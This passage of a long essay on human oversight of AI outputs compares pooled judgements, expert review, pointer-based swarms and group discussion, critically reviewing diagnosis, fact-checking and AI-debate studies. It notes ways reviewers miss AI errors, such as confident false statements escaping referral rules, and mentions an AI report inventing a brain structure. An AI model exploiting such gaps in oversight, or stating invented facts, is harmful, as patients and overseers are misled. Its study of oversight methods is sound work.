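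An individual or group counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among its top three. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, pairs about 75%, groups of five about 80% and groups of nine 85.6%. The scoring may explain part of the gain, because someone who names one disease has one chance to be right, while a group can usually fill all three places. But when Barnett and colleagues counted only each person's first choice and the group's top answer, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

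The groups also beat specialists. On 166 cases in their own specialties, 54 specialists were right 66.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for pairs of non-specialists and 85.5% for groups of nine. However, individual non-specialists were right 63.9% of the time, so the specialists' advantage over them was only 2.4 points. A group can easily outperform an expert who is hardly better than its members. This would be much harder if the task required knowledge that only the expert had.

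Nearly 80% of the participants were trainees, and the cases were written exercises. A single researcher judged whether each free-text answer matched the correct diagnosis, although two researchers had first tested their agreement on sample cases and reached a kappa of 0.70. These limitations probably affect the individual and group scores about equally.

Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, tested pooling under more realistic conditions. They used data from 260 British general practitioners who had each diagnosed nine written cases and 30 who had each seen 12 actors playing patients. The doctors had worked separately, and the researchers simulated groups of three to nine. The group's most common diagnosis was consistently more accurate than the average doctor's. Choosing the most confident doctor's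 diagnosis helped only slightly with the written cases and not at all with the actors. Following the most experienced doctor generally lowered accuracy, so a hospital that gives its senior clinician the casting vote may be making its diagnoses worse.

Pooling lowered accuracy in one of the nine written cases and, when the doctors had no computer support, in five of the 12 cases with actors. In an open question such as a diagnosis, the correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any wrong answer, even if it gets less than half. If 40% of doctors name the right disease, a large group will usually be right when the other 60% split their votes over several wrong ones, but usually wrong when 45% of doctors make the same mistake. The doctors averaged 63% on the written cases but only 48% with the actors, which probably explains why pooling helped less with the actors.

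Some of the doctors also had a computer program that listed possible diagnoses at the start of the consultation. The list raised individual accuracy to 69% on written cases and 57% with actors. On written cases, three doctors without the list did about as well as one doctor with it. With actors, one doctor with the list did better than any group without it. Pooling the answers of doctors who had all seen the list was the most accurate method in both settings. Showing reviewers a checklist of common faults before they read an AI output might help similarly, but Blanchard and colleagues did not test this.

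*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured how much shared errors reduce the benefit of pooling judgements in cancer diagnosis. Participants who worked without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and majority votes of simulated committees were right 70.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the votes would have been right 75.6% of the time. Shared errors therefore removed about two thirds of the possible gain.

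Participants who had AI assistance while diagnosing made more varied errors and gained more from pooling. This is some evidence against the concern that seeing an AI's answer makes everyone repeat its mistakes. But the participants were using the AI's advice, not reviewing its output, so the concern could still apply to oversight.

### Groups that include AI models

An AI model can also be a member of the group. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 2,133 cases from the platform that Barnett and colleagues had used, along with 40,762 answers from doctors. They asked five language models for ranked diagnoses and added up points for each disease, again giving more points to higher ranks. They weighted each model by its accuracy on other cases, but gave all doctors the same weight because many had solved too few cases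 to estimate their individual skill reliably.

Four of the five models beat the average doctor, and the five together outperformed 85% of the doctors. Groups that mixed doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models. Replacing one doctor in a group with one of the two best models also improved the group. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped a little. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to people and models making different errors, since doctors often knew the correct diagnosis when the models failed.

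The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind current systems. Doctors may have less to add when a model is right more often, so the size of the benefit in 2025 is a poor guide to its size now. Two of the paper's authors co-founded the platform that supplied the cases and have a financial interest in it.

The experiment nonetheless suggests a way to oversee an AI system that gives diagnoses. A hospital could ask a few doctors to diagnose a case without seeing the AI's answer or explanation, and look more closely whenever their pooled diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors could not be misled by a persuasive explanation because they would not have read it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues more generally for combining independent human and AI judgements. But doctors would have to diagnose every case from scratch, and they would miss a false statement in the AI's report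 if its final diagnosis was correct, as could have happened with the invented brain structure in the Med-Gemini paper.

### Two experiments with news stories

Judging news is closer to reviewing AI text, because both start with finished, fluent claims that may be false. Companies have also already replaced experts with crowds in this field. According to *Trust the crowd*, Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its expert fact-checking programme with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Two experiments published in 2021 reached opposite conclusions about whether ordinary people can match professional fact-checkers.

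In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 20 articles each, from a set of 207. The raters saw only the headline and opening lines, and half also saw the publisher's name. Each rating took about 36 seconds. Three professional fact-checkers separately researched every article and could spend up to 30 minutes on each.

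The professionals often disagreed. All three chose the same category, such as true or misleading, for only 49.3% of articles, and their kappa was 0.38. Their numerical accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. The researchers then formed small groups of laypeople with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When the publisher's name was visible, the average rating of eight laypeople had a correlation of 0.58 with the average professional rating, not significantly below the 0.62 among professionals. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above 0.62. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small, balanced crowd can match professional fact-checkers.

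But their main comparison is too generous to the crowd. It compares the crowd with the average of three professionals, while each professional is compared with only one other. If the ratings of any two professionals have correlation r, the expected correlation between a further professional's ratings and the average of m others is

r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.62 and m = 3, this gives 0.72. A fourth professional should therefore have agreed with the average more closely than the 22 laypeople did.

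Allen and colleagues also had four professional journalists check the same articles, and their average rating correlated at 0.81 with that of the original three professionals. A few pooled professionals thus agreed with other professionals much more closely than 22 pooled laypeople did. The crowd's result is still impressive for people who spent half a minute on a headline and did no research. Eight of their ratings took less than five minutes of work in total.

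The crowd could also separate true articles from the rest fairly well. With 26 people and the publisher's name visible, the AUC was 0.86. It was at least 0.90 for articles on which the professionals were unanimous and at most 0.78 for the others. This is probably both because laypeople and professionals find the same articles difficult and because the professional majority is a less reliable reference for disputed articles.

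Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, found that crowds did worse than professionals. They collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular news stories, all within 72 hours of publication. Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, report that an individual professional agreed with the most common verdict of the other professionals 72.8% of the time. The most common verdict of a group of ordinary people matched the professionals less than 63% of the time, whether the group was random or politically balanced. Groups with high political knowledge reached 64%.

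Machine learning improved on these simple votes. The best models used evaluations from 25 ordinary people or ten knowledgeable ones and reached 68%, close to the professional benchmark of 69.4% for that set of articles.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Selected by Facebook's systems as potentially misleading, widely shared or about civic or health topics, from mainstream and low-quality publishers | The most popular stories from low-quality publishers |
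| Age of stories | Many were months or years old | Less than 72 hours |
| What laypeople saw | Headline and opening lines, sometimes the publisher | Full article |
| Reference standard | Average rating or most common verdict of three professionals | Most common verdict of the professionals |
| Benchmark for the crowd | Agreement between two professionals | Agreement of one professional with the verdict of the others |

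Sanderson and Tucker think the selection of stories could explain much of the difference. In their preliminary, unpublished research, people were much better at judging mainstream news than news from low-quality publishers. The publisher's name alone is a useful clue when a set contains both kinds of publisher, but when every story comes from a source known for false news, readers have to judge the claims themselves.

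The age of the stories may matter as much. A fact-checker who researches an old article can draw on what others have published since, so the reference standard is likely to be more reliable than for a story from yesterday. Laypeople may also remember how an old story turned out.

It is less clear whether reading the full article hurts or helps. The full text adds evidence, but also persuasive detail. Sanderson and Tucker report that, in another study, whether people read the full article affected their ability to judge news. Allen and colleagues suggest that reading the whole article or researching its claims might have made their crowd more accurate, though it would have taken more time.

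The two experiments also disagree partly because they used different benchmarks. Godel and colleagues compared both the crowd and an individual professional with a group of professionals, which is the fairer method. By a similar standard, the crowd in the other experiment would also have fallen somewhat short. The two results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. However, neither experiment varied one design choice at a time, so nobody can say how much each choice contributed to the disagreement.

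The less favourable result probably applies better to most AI oversight. A new AI answer resembles a fresh news story, since nobody has checked it and the reviewer usually needs to read all of it. But many AI errors are accidental, unlike false news, which is often meant to deceive. Reviewers may also have source documents that make an AI summary much easier to check than a news report.

### Crowds judging the work of AI systems

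The benefit of pooling is clearer for comparing AI systems than for judging whether a single output is acceptable. The researchers in *Ideation Arena* often disagreed about individual proposals, but their pooled preferences gave a stable ranking of 24 systems. Chen and colleagues recalculated the ranking 200 times, leaving out half of the researchers each time, and the recalculated rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking.

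This is possible because each system took part in more than 400 comparisons. Across 500 comparisons with independent errors, chance would typically move a system's win rate by only about two percentage points, so a system that wins 56% of the time would stand out from one that wins half, even though a single comparison would reveal almost nothing.

A stable ranking can still reflect a shared bias. When two systems had similar ratings, the researchers preferred the longer proposal in 52.8% to 58.7% of comparisons, depending on what they were judging. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.75 to 0.88. Longer proposals may contain more useful detail, so some of the preference for them could be justified.

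Replacing experts with untrained workers can also change what a score measures. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts, crowd workers and a language model rated 21 aspects of empathic communication, a task close to evaluating a chatbot's emotional support. The model tended to agree more with the experts on aspects where the experts agreed more with one another. The correlation between these two levels of agreement, both measured by kappa, was 0.67 for the model but only 0.17 for crowd workers. Crowd workers could disagree with the experts even on aspects that the experts found relatively clear, which suggests that they understood those aspects differently. If so, adding more crowd workers would make the score more precise but would not make it measure what the experts were judging.

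### When to use a crowd and when to use an expert

A crowd is most likely to beat an expert when it nearly meets the jury theorem's conditions and the task doesn't need specialist knowledge. The task of diagnosing the teaching cases met these conditions well enough for crowds of non-specialists to beat specialists. Comparing two AI systems by rating many outputs may meet them too, because individual mistakes can cancel out across the ratings.

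An expert is the safer choice when most people would miss what is misleading about an output, or when checking it takes research or knowledge that the crowd lacks. Choosing the crowd's members carefully may narrow the gap. Godel and colleagues got their best results from people with high political knowledge. Allen and colleagues found that choosing such people roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the agreement between professionals, but did not significantly improve the results of a crowd of 26.

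A second expert working separately is likely to be a better investment than a large crowd, if the organisation can afford one. In Barnett and colleagues' study, going from one person to two added 12.5 percentage points, more than the next seven people combined. The professional journalists' close agreement with the fact-checkers also favours pooling a few skilled people. Two experts who give yes-or-no verdicts can tie, so the organisation would need a rule for ties, such as holding back any output that either expert objects to.

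Outputs that experts are likely to dispute are hard to identify in advance, which makes it difficult to save money by getting second opinions only on those. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the chatbot's answer and the wording of the criterion, and reached an AUC of only 0.58. An organisation that wants to know how often its experts disagree therefore needs two of them to review a random sample of outputs, including ones that look unproblematic.

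## Swarms in which people steer a shared pointer

Members of a swarm silently steer one pointer on a shared screen towards an answer, and each can change direction on seeing where the group is heading. Swarms are meant to let people reconsider, which they can't do when separate answers are pooled, and to keep senior or talkative people from dominating, as they can in open discussion.

The US company Unanimous AI developed a platform for steering a shared pointer in 2015 and modelled it on the way honeybees choose a nest site. Scout bees signal support for rival sites, and the swarm takes the first site whose support passes a threshold. The analogy explains the design but isn't evidence that the method works for people. The word "swarm" is also used more loosely. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, apply it to averaging separate answers from language models, with no people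 involved and no contact between the models.

### How a swarm reaches an answer

Someone first has to write a question with a fixed set of answers. The answers appear around the edge of a hexagon, with a graphical puck in the middle. If the group is checking an AI-written scan report, for example, the question might be how likely the report is to contain a serious error, and the answers might be five probability ranges.

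Each member moves a magnet with a mouse or touchscreen, and the magnet pulls the puck towards it. The magnet pulls harder the closer it is to the puck's edge, but exerts no force if it touches the edge. A server combines the pulls, moves the puck and shows everyone its new position. Members then adjust their pulls, and the cycle repeats until the puck reaches an answer. In the early version described in *Swarm AI to Detect Deceit in Facial Expressions* (Rosenberg, Hornbostel and Pescetelli, 2017), members could adjust their pull every 200 milliseconds. Anyone who stops adjusting falls behind the moving puck and loses influence.

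A swarm usually has 60 seconds to answer. Shah, Astuto and colleagues (2021) explain in *Utilizing a digital swarm intelligence platform to improve consensus among radiologists* that if the members strongly disagree, the puck may not reach any answer in time, and the platform then records "no consensus". An organisation overseeing an AI system could treat this result as a reason to hold the system's output and send it to someone else.

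Swarms differ in what members can see. Rosenberg and colleagues showed people only the puck and their own magnet. *Analysis of Human Behaviors in Real-Time Swarms*, by Willcox, Rosenberg and Domnauer, examines a version in which everyone could see everyone else's pull. Members can then see roughly how many people support each answer, which may make it easier for an early majority to draw in the rest.

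The software adjusts the strength of each member's magnet according to their conviction, which it estimates from how the magnet moves compared with the others. Shah and colleagues list the factors that affect the result, including the members' first preferences, whether they stick to them, the strength of their conviction and the type of answers offered. But the algorithm is proprietary, and none of the papers gives the formula that turns these factors into weights. An organisation therefore could not fully explain why a swarm had approved an output. Outside researchers also cannot easily tell how much of a swarm's performance comes from interaction between its members and how much comes from the weights.

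One later step is public. Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, asked swarms to choose among five ranges of probability, and then calculated a more precise value from the pulls:

refined probability = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = F(i)² / Σ F(a)²

Here F(i) is the pull towards range i, vᵢ is the midpoint of that range, and the denominator sums over all the ranges. Suppose 60% of the pull went towards the range 5–25% (midpoint 15%) and 40% towards 0–5% (midpoint 2.5%). Squaring the pulls moves the result towards the range with more support. The weights become about 0.69 and 0.31, so the refined probability is 11.2%, whereas the plain shares would give 10%.

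A swarm could improve on a vote if people who know the answer hold their position while people who are guessing give way. Becker and colleagues' networks probably became more accurate in a similar way. The risk is that people who are confidently wrong also hold their position. If six of nine clinicians are sure that a report with an invented brain structure is fine, the three who noticed the error can pull the pointer steadily the other way, but they can't show the others which word is wrong.

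Willcox and colleagues studied how members behaved in ten groups of 21 to 25 people, who rated the importance of 25 school subjects from 1 to 5, first in a survey and then as swarms. The swarms averaged 18.8 seconds per question. Members spent about 80% of that time pulling for their first choice, but 44% switched at least once, usually to an answer closer to the group's median. Estimates converged similarly in the Zurich experiment.

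Swarm members also ended up pulling for answers that were, on average, 0.7 points higher than their survey answers. These questions have no correct answers, so the higher ratings may be better or worse than the survey's. But an organisation that used swarms to score AI outputs should check whether the method inflates the scores.

### Radiologists looking for pneumonia

*Artificial Swarm Intelligence employed to Amplify Diagnostic Accuracy in Radiology* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2018) reports the first medical test, a small one in which eight radiologists judged 50 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, every radiologist first chose one of five probability ranges alone. The eight then formed a swarm, which chose a range and then a more precise value within it in under 90 seconds. Individual radiologists were right 73% of the time on average, and the swarm 82%.

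The paper does not compare the swarm with simply pooling the eight radiologists' separate answers, so the gain may have had nothing to do with the swarm. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of three radiologists would have been right 82% of the time. Real errors overlap, so three would probably have done worse, but eight might still have reached 82%.

The individual answers were also coarser than the swarm's. A radiologist who chose the range 40–60% gave no clear verdict for or against pneumonia, while the swarm could settle on a value above or below 50%.

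Patel and colleagues added the missing comparison a year later. They divided 13 radiologists into groups of seven and six, and both groups judged the same 50 X-rays, 20 of which showed pneumonia. For each X-ray, the radiologists first spent up to a minute individually estimating the probability of pneumonia, then formed a swarm. The researchers also averaged the individual estimates and counted an average above 50% as a diagnosis of pneumonia. The table combines the two groups.

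| Measure | Average radiologist | Pooled average | Swarm | Does the paper mark the swarm as significantly different from the pooled average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 80% | 84% | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 62.5% | 70% | Yes |
| Specificity | 85% | 91.7% | 93.3% | Yes |
| AUC | 0.785 | 0.853 | 0.868 | No |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.179 | 0.140 | 0.134 | No |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.266 | 0.264 | 0.233 | Yes |

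The average radiologist's sensitivity and specificity in the table are weighted averages of the two groups' results. The paper gives combined figures of 52% and 69%, which must be mistaken because both groups did better than that.

The swarm thus beat the average radiologist by eight points but plain pooling by only four. Those four points are two X-rays in each group, where the swarm was right on 42 of the 50 and the pooled average on 40. The paper does not mark this difference in accuracy as significant within either group alone. It becomes significant only when the researchers combine the groups, which doubles the number of diagnoses but not the number of X-rays.

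The AUC and Brier score suggest that the swarm's probabilities were hardly better than the pooled ones. The pooled average was almost as good at ranking the X-rays from least to most suspicious, so part of the swarm's advantage may depend on the cutoff the researchers chose between yes and no. Averaging probabilities also gives confident people more influence than a simple vote does, without requiring them to interact, which may be why the pooled average came so close to the swarm.

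The swarm's advantage is clearer on mean absolute error, the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, but this measure rewards exaggeration. A radiologist who thinks pneumonia is 70% likely can expect an error of 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%. A method that produces more extreme probabilities can therefore score better without drawing on better information.

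Practice may also have helped the swarm, since its members had just judged each X-ray alone. No comparison group judged the X-rays twice without forming a swarm.

One strength of the reference standard is that Patel and colleagues based it on follow-up scans, treatment and recovery, not just on another radiologist's opinion. But they included an X-ray only if the original radiologist's reading matched this later evidence. This excluded any X-ray that had misled that radiologist, and such X-rays may be the most likely to mislead a whole group.

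Later descriptions of this research have overstated the result. Willcox and colleagues write that swarming at Stanford reduced diagnostic errors by over 30% compared with groups that voted or averaged their probabilities. Neither pneumonia paper reports this. The 33% reduction in the 2018 paper is relative to individual radiologists. In the 2019 paper, the error rate was 20% with the pooled average and 16% with the swarms, a relative reduction of 20%.

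### A second opinion on an AI model's diagnoses

The 2019 paper also contains the case closest to AI oversight. An image-recognition model called CheXMax had given a probability of pneumonia for each of the 50 X-rays. Its probabilities were generally low, so the researchers counted anything above 4.008% as a diagnosis of pneumonia, a cutoff they had chosen using other X-rays. The model was right 82% of the time, about as often as the swarms, but it made different mistakes. It caught 90% of the pneumonia cases and correctly cleared only 77% of the other X-rays, while the swarms caught 70% and cleared 93%.

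Patel and colleagues let the model decide the clear cases and referred the doubtful ones to the swarms. They defined doubtful as a probability between 2.5% and 5.5%, which covered 20 X-rays. Both swarms had judged all 20, giving 40 second opinions. The swarm agreed with the model in 29 of these. In the other 11, the model had weakly diagnosed pneumonia and the swarm overturned the diagnosis, correctly in 10 cases. Accuracy rose from 82% to 91% when the swarms' diagnoses replaced the model's doubtful ones.

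How strongly this supports letting swarms overrule AI systems depends on which cases the swarms receive. Across all the X-rays, the swarms and the model disagreed 24 times, and the paper reports that each was right 12 times, although the accuracy figures imply 13 for the swarms and 11 for the model. If the swarms were right in 10 of the 11 disagreements over doubtful cases, they were right in only two or three of the other 13. Letting the swarms decide every case would have given an accuracy of 84%.

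When the model's probability was close to the cutoff, its diagnosis carried little information, so a reasonably accurate second opinion could easily improve on it. The model was usually right when its probability was further from the cutoff, and a swarm that overruled it in those cases usually introduced an error.

Patel and colleagues call their referral band a fair range around the model's cutoff, but do not say that they fixed it before seeing the results. They also tested other bands by referring equal numbers of positive and negative diagnoses, starting with those closest to the cutoff. Accuracy was between 88% and 92% when they referred 16% to 32% of the X-rays, and fell when they referred more. The exact limits therefore mattered little for these 50 X-rays. But this test reused the same X-rays, so a hospital would need to test the band on new cases.

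The paper's figures also make it possible to work out which of the model's mistakes the swarms corrected. The model was wrong on seven of the 20 referred X-rays. Five were false alarms, and both swarms rejected all five, which accounts for the 10 correct reversals. The other two were the only pneumonia cases the model missed in the whole test, and both swarms missed them too. In AI oversight, failing to catch such misses would be a serious weakness wherever the main danger is that the system overlooks something.

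The paper also doesn't report how plain pooling would have done as the second opinion. The pooled average cleared almost as many healthy X-rays as the swarms, so it might have rejected most of the same false alarms. If so, a hospital could get much of the benefit from radiologists who work at different times, without bringing several together for a two-hour session.

The radiologists did not see the model's diagnoses, so they weren't reviewing its work. A referral rule like this one would also be harder to apply to an AI system that writes text. CheXMax gave a probability for every X-ray, which made the doubtful cases easy to find, but an AI-written report may come with no usable measure of confidence. If the report states an error with full confidence, the rule would never send it to the swarm.

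### Damage on knee scans

Shah and colleagues tested swarms on a harder task, finding damage to the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee. Three specialist radiologists and five trainees each read 36 MRI scans alone, then read the same scans as swarms 15 days later. After another 15 days, three of the trainees read them as a smaller swarm. The researchers compared each answer with what a surgeon had found during keyhole surgery: no damage, damage in one part of the meniscus, or damage in several parts.

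When the specialists worked alone, they agreed poorly with the surgeons, with kappas from 0.08 to 0.29. The table compares three ways of getting one answer from each group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | Majority vote | Most confident reader | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.24) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.35) | 0.34 (0.16 to 0.53) |
| Three trainees | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.09) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.17) | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.47) |
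| Five trainees | 0.07 (−0.04 to 0.19) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.26) | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.61) |

All three swarms did better than the votes, but the intervals are wide and overlap, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that 36 scans were too few to show a statistically significant difference. Even the best kappa is low. The readers saw only one series of images from each scan and had a minute to examine it before the swarm began, which probably made the task harder than it is in normal practice.

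The majority vote was also an unusually weak baseline. Most readers tended to see damage in healthy knees, so voting reinforced their mistake. The specialists' majority flagged all 21 damaged knees but cleared only two of the 15 healthy ones, and the trainees' majorities cleared none. The specialist swarm cleared eight healthy knees but missed two damaged ones that the vote had flagged. Flagging a knee only when all three specialists saw damage might have cleared more healthy knees without a swarm, but the paper does not test this.

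The swarm's advantage also depended on the reference standard. When Shah and colleagues used the most senior specialist's reading instead of the surgeons' findings, the five trainees had a kappa of 0.39 as a swarm and 0.32 by majority vote, so the gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.07. The specialist and the trainees had looked at the same limited images, so they may have shared some errors that the surgeons avoided.

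The 15-day break made readers less likely to remember their first answers, but it did not rule out a practice effect. The five trainees also failed to reach a consensus on one scan, which the researchers left out of the comparison with the majority vote. Leaving out one scan has little effect on the result, but in real oversight somebody would still have to decide what to do with such a case.

### Telling real smiles from false ones

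The largest advantage over plain pooling comes from the study of smiles by Rosenberg, Hornbostel and Pescetelli. They recruited 168 people online and divided them into five groups of 30 to 35. Participants watched 20 three-second videos and judged whether each smile was genuine or produced on command. They did this once alone and once in a swarm, where they could not talk to one another.

Individuals were wrong about 33% of the time. The most popular answer in each group was wrong on an average of 5.8 of the 20 videos, or 29%, and the swarms were wrong on 3.6, or 18%. If everyone's errors had been independent and the videos equally difficult, a majority of about 30 people would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. Most of the group must therefore have misjudged some of the same videos, and the swarms apparently corrected some of these shared errors.

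*The wisdom of the crowd versus the power of the swarm* (Magoulas, 2023) describes a company experiment that had a similar result. Small groups tried to recognise emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Individuals were wrong 31.5% of the time, the most popular answers 25.9% and the swarms 15.3%.

These tasks may suit swarms particularly well. People judge faces quickly and often cannot explain their impressions, so a hesitant or steady pull may show how sure they are, which a yes-or-no vote leaves out. The pneumonia study offers some support for this, because its pooling method let people express their confidence and the swarm's advantage was much smaller. But the smile study did not ask for confidence, so it cannot show whether a confidence-weighted vote would have matched the swarm.

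The study also has familiar weaknesses. Everyone judged the same videos twice, and the paper does not give the order of the two rounds. Its significance test compares the swarms with individuals, not with the most popular answers. The study had 168 participants but only 20 videos, so we cannot be sure the result would hold for other smiles, let alone for AI outputs.

### Tests by outsiders

The two pneumonia papers and the smile paper have authors from Unanimous AI, which sells the method. That is a reason to look closely at what each paper compares the swarm with, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The knee study had no company authors, though the company gave the researchers free access to the platform.

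Magoulas's master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam is another outside test run on the company's platform. He asked 48 friends, relatives and acquaintances ten questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's population is left-handed. He used a newer version of the software that replaces the puck with sliders. Participants had 25 seconds to answer alone, then another 25 seconds to revise their answers while seeing everyone else's change.

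Contact made the group's average more accurate on five questions, made it less accurate on four, and did not change it on one. Three of the improvements were statistically significant, and none of the declines were. Over all ten questions, the error of the group's average fell slightly, from 9.9 to 9.0 percentage points. The average error of individuals fell more, from 15.7 to 12.7 points. The Zurich experiment had a similar pattern.

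The software itself can affect the answer. To discourage idleness, the platform told people to move their slider by at least two points in each round. When asked what share of the planet is covered by water, the group averaged 71% before participants interacted, which is almost exactly right. Afterwards the average was 73%, and 18 of the 48 participants had moved by exactly two points. Magoulas suggests that the rule may have pushed people away from an answer they already knew.

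His experiment can't separate the effects of contact from those of practice either. It provides little evidence about the puck, because people who see one another's numbers have different information from people who see only where a puck is moving.

Swarms have shown some promising results against plain pooling, but these rest on few test items and come mostly from the company that sells swarms. None of these experiments asked people to review text from a current AI system. A better trial would plant known errors in such text and have some people judge it twice on their own. It would then compare the swarms with those people's pooled second answers, taking their confidence into account. Using hundreds of outputs instead of 20 or 50 would make a difference of a few points much stronger evidence.

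### Which oversight tasks suit a swarm

If the method works, it suits narrow questions that people can answer at a glance. A swarm could judge whether a chatbot's reply sounds threatening, or how likely an image is to be fake. It could also give a second opinion when an AI system is uncertain, as in the pneumonia study. It suits fact-checking less well, because a minute leaves little time to look anything up and a person with the right source can't show it to the others.

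The 60-second limit also makes swarms look faster than they are, because the clock starts only once all the members are present and have seen the output. Paying members to wait for cases is expensive. An AI agent can do a lot in a minute, so it would have to pause while the swarm decides.

A swarm also cannot find a problem that its question leaves out. If members are asked whether a medical summary contains a false statement, they cannot report that it omits an allergy. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (2024) acknowledges that choosing among preset answers is too narrow for complex, open-ended problems, and presents linked conversations as a way for large groups to exchange reasons as well as preferences.

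## Group discussion, from small panels to linked conversations

Discussion lets people exchange the reasons that votes and swarms leave out. But it takes longer than a vote, and a persuasive argument can be wrong, so it is worth the time only if it produces a better verdict than pooling the same people's answers without discussion.

### Averaging the answers of small groups

Some of the best evidence for discussion comes from an audience of 5,180 people at a live event. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked them eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

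Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. It was also more accurate than the average of the first answers from the same 20 people. However, one group's answer was no better than the average of five separate answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten separate answers. On questions like these, a hospital would improve on plain pooling by averaging the answers of four panels of five, but not by using a single panel.

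The reason is that discussion had two opposite effects. It reduced the error that people shared, but it also pushed the groups further apart from one another. The expected squared error of an average of m independent answers is

E = b² + v/m

where b is the shared error and v is the variance of the answers. Suppose separate answers are too high by 10 on average, with a variance of 400, while the answers of five-person groups are too high by only 6, with a variance of 144. Five separate answers and one group then have the same expected squared error, 180. With 20 people, separate answers give 120 and four groups give 72. Even 1,400 separate answers give 100, because averaging does nothing about the shared error.

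Practice doesn't explain the improvement, because when people answered the undiscussed questions a second time, the error of their average fell by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also tested seven simple rules that groups might have followed, such as trusting the most confident member or ignoring extreme answers, and the real groups were more accurate than any of these rules. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

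The groups discussed only four questions, all numerical estimates, so the result applies best to scoring AI outputs. An organisation with 20 reviewers could split them into four panels that don't communicate with each other and average the panels' scores. It could also ask reviewers for private scores after the discussions. In the experiment, the average of five private answers given after discussion, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the first answers in the auditorium.

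### Arguing about answers that are right or wrong

Checking a text for errors is different, because one good argument can settle the question. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) had online workers argue in real time about difficult questions, replying to one another's specific reasons. On relation extraction, which means working out from a text how people or things are related, the average worker's accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points. An earlier system, which showed workers general justifications instead, had raised it by 6.8 points. In a word game with many possible answers, live argument raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

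Pooling the workers' separate answers might also have beaten the average worker. But the comparison with the earlier system suggests that replying to someone's own reasoning helps more than presenting a ready-made argument.

Discussion can also be used to settle disputed labels, as it was among retina specialists in a 2018 study by Krause and colleagues. These labels can then serve as the reference standard for other judges. But if a majority vote counts as wrong whenever it differs from the discussed label, the comparison shows only how often discussion changes the answer, not how often it improves it.

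Chess puzzles avoid this problem because a chess engine can rank the moves. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) recorded 107 small groups that each discussed three puzzles by text. Members chose one of five moves alone, discussed the puzzle and then chose again. The best move scored 1, the second-best 1/2, the third-best 1/3, and so on. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.55. No group went without discussion, so some of the gain may come from seeing the puzzle twice.

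Scores fell in 114 of the 321 discussions, which the average does not show. They rose in 157 and stayed the same in 50. In 52 discussions, the best move went from a minority choice to the group's most common answer. In another 11, the group settled on a best move that nobody had chosen alone. But in 60, at least one person had started with the best move and the group ended up favouring a different one, which is a further reason to record votes before a discussion. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on recognising AI-written text also found large differences between groups.

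*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments that most closely resemble supervising a capable AI system. In five experiments, 507 non-experts each chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then read AI arguments and chose again. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, the accuracy of people judging alone rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one copy argued for a single statement, accuracy did not improve.

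Carro and colleagues also tried several ways of combining judges, including discussion and voting. Weighted voting did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion perhaps helped less because the judges had already read the main arguments on both sides and had little to add. The experiments were too small to rank the methods with confidence.

### How linked conversations work

Conversation works best with about four to seven people, because in a larger group each person gets less time to speak. Linked conversations are meant to get around this limit. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work on Thinkscape, a platform from Unanimous AI, which also developed the pointer-based swarms.

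Suppose 27 clinicians use the platform to check the scan report with the invented brain structure. The software randomly divides them into six groups of four or five, each with its own text chat and an AI agent. The groups have about five minutes to talk, while each agent follows its group's chat and picks out useful points. A point consists of an answer, the reasons for or against it and an estimate of how confident people are.

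A central program tracks which points each group has seen and which answer it favours. For each group, it then selects the new point that most strongly challenges that answer, and the group's agent adds it to the chat as an ordinary remark. If one group notices the word "basilar", the other five could hear about it within minutes, even if they were about to approve the report.

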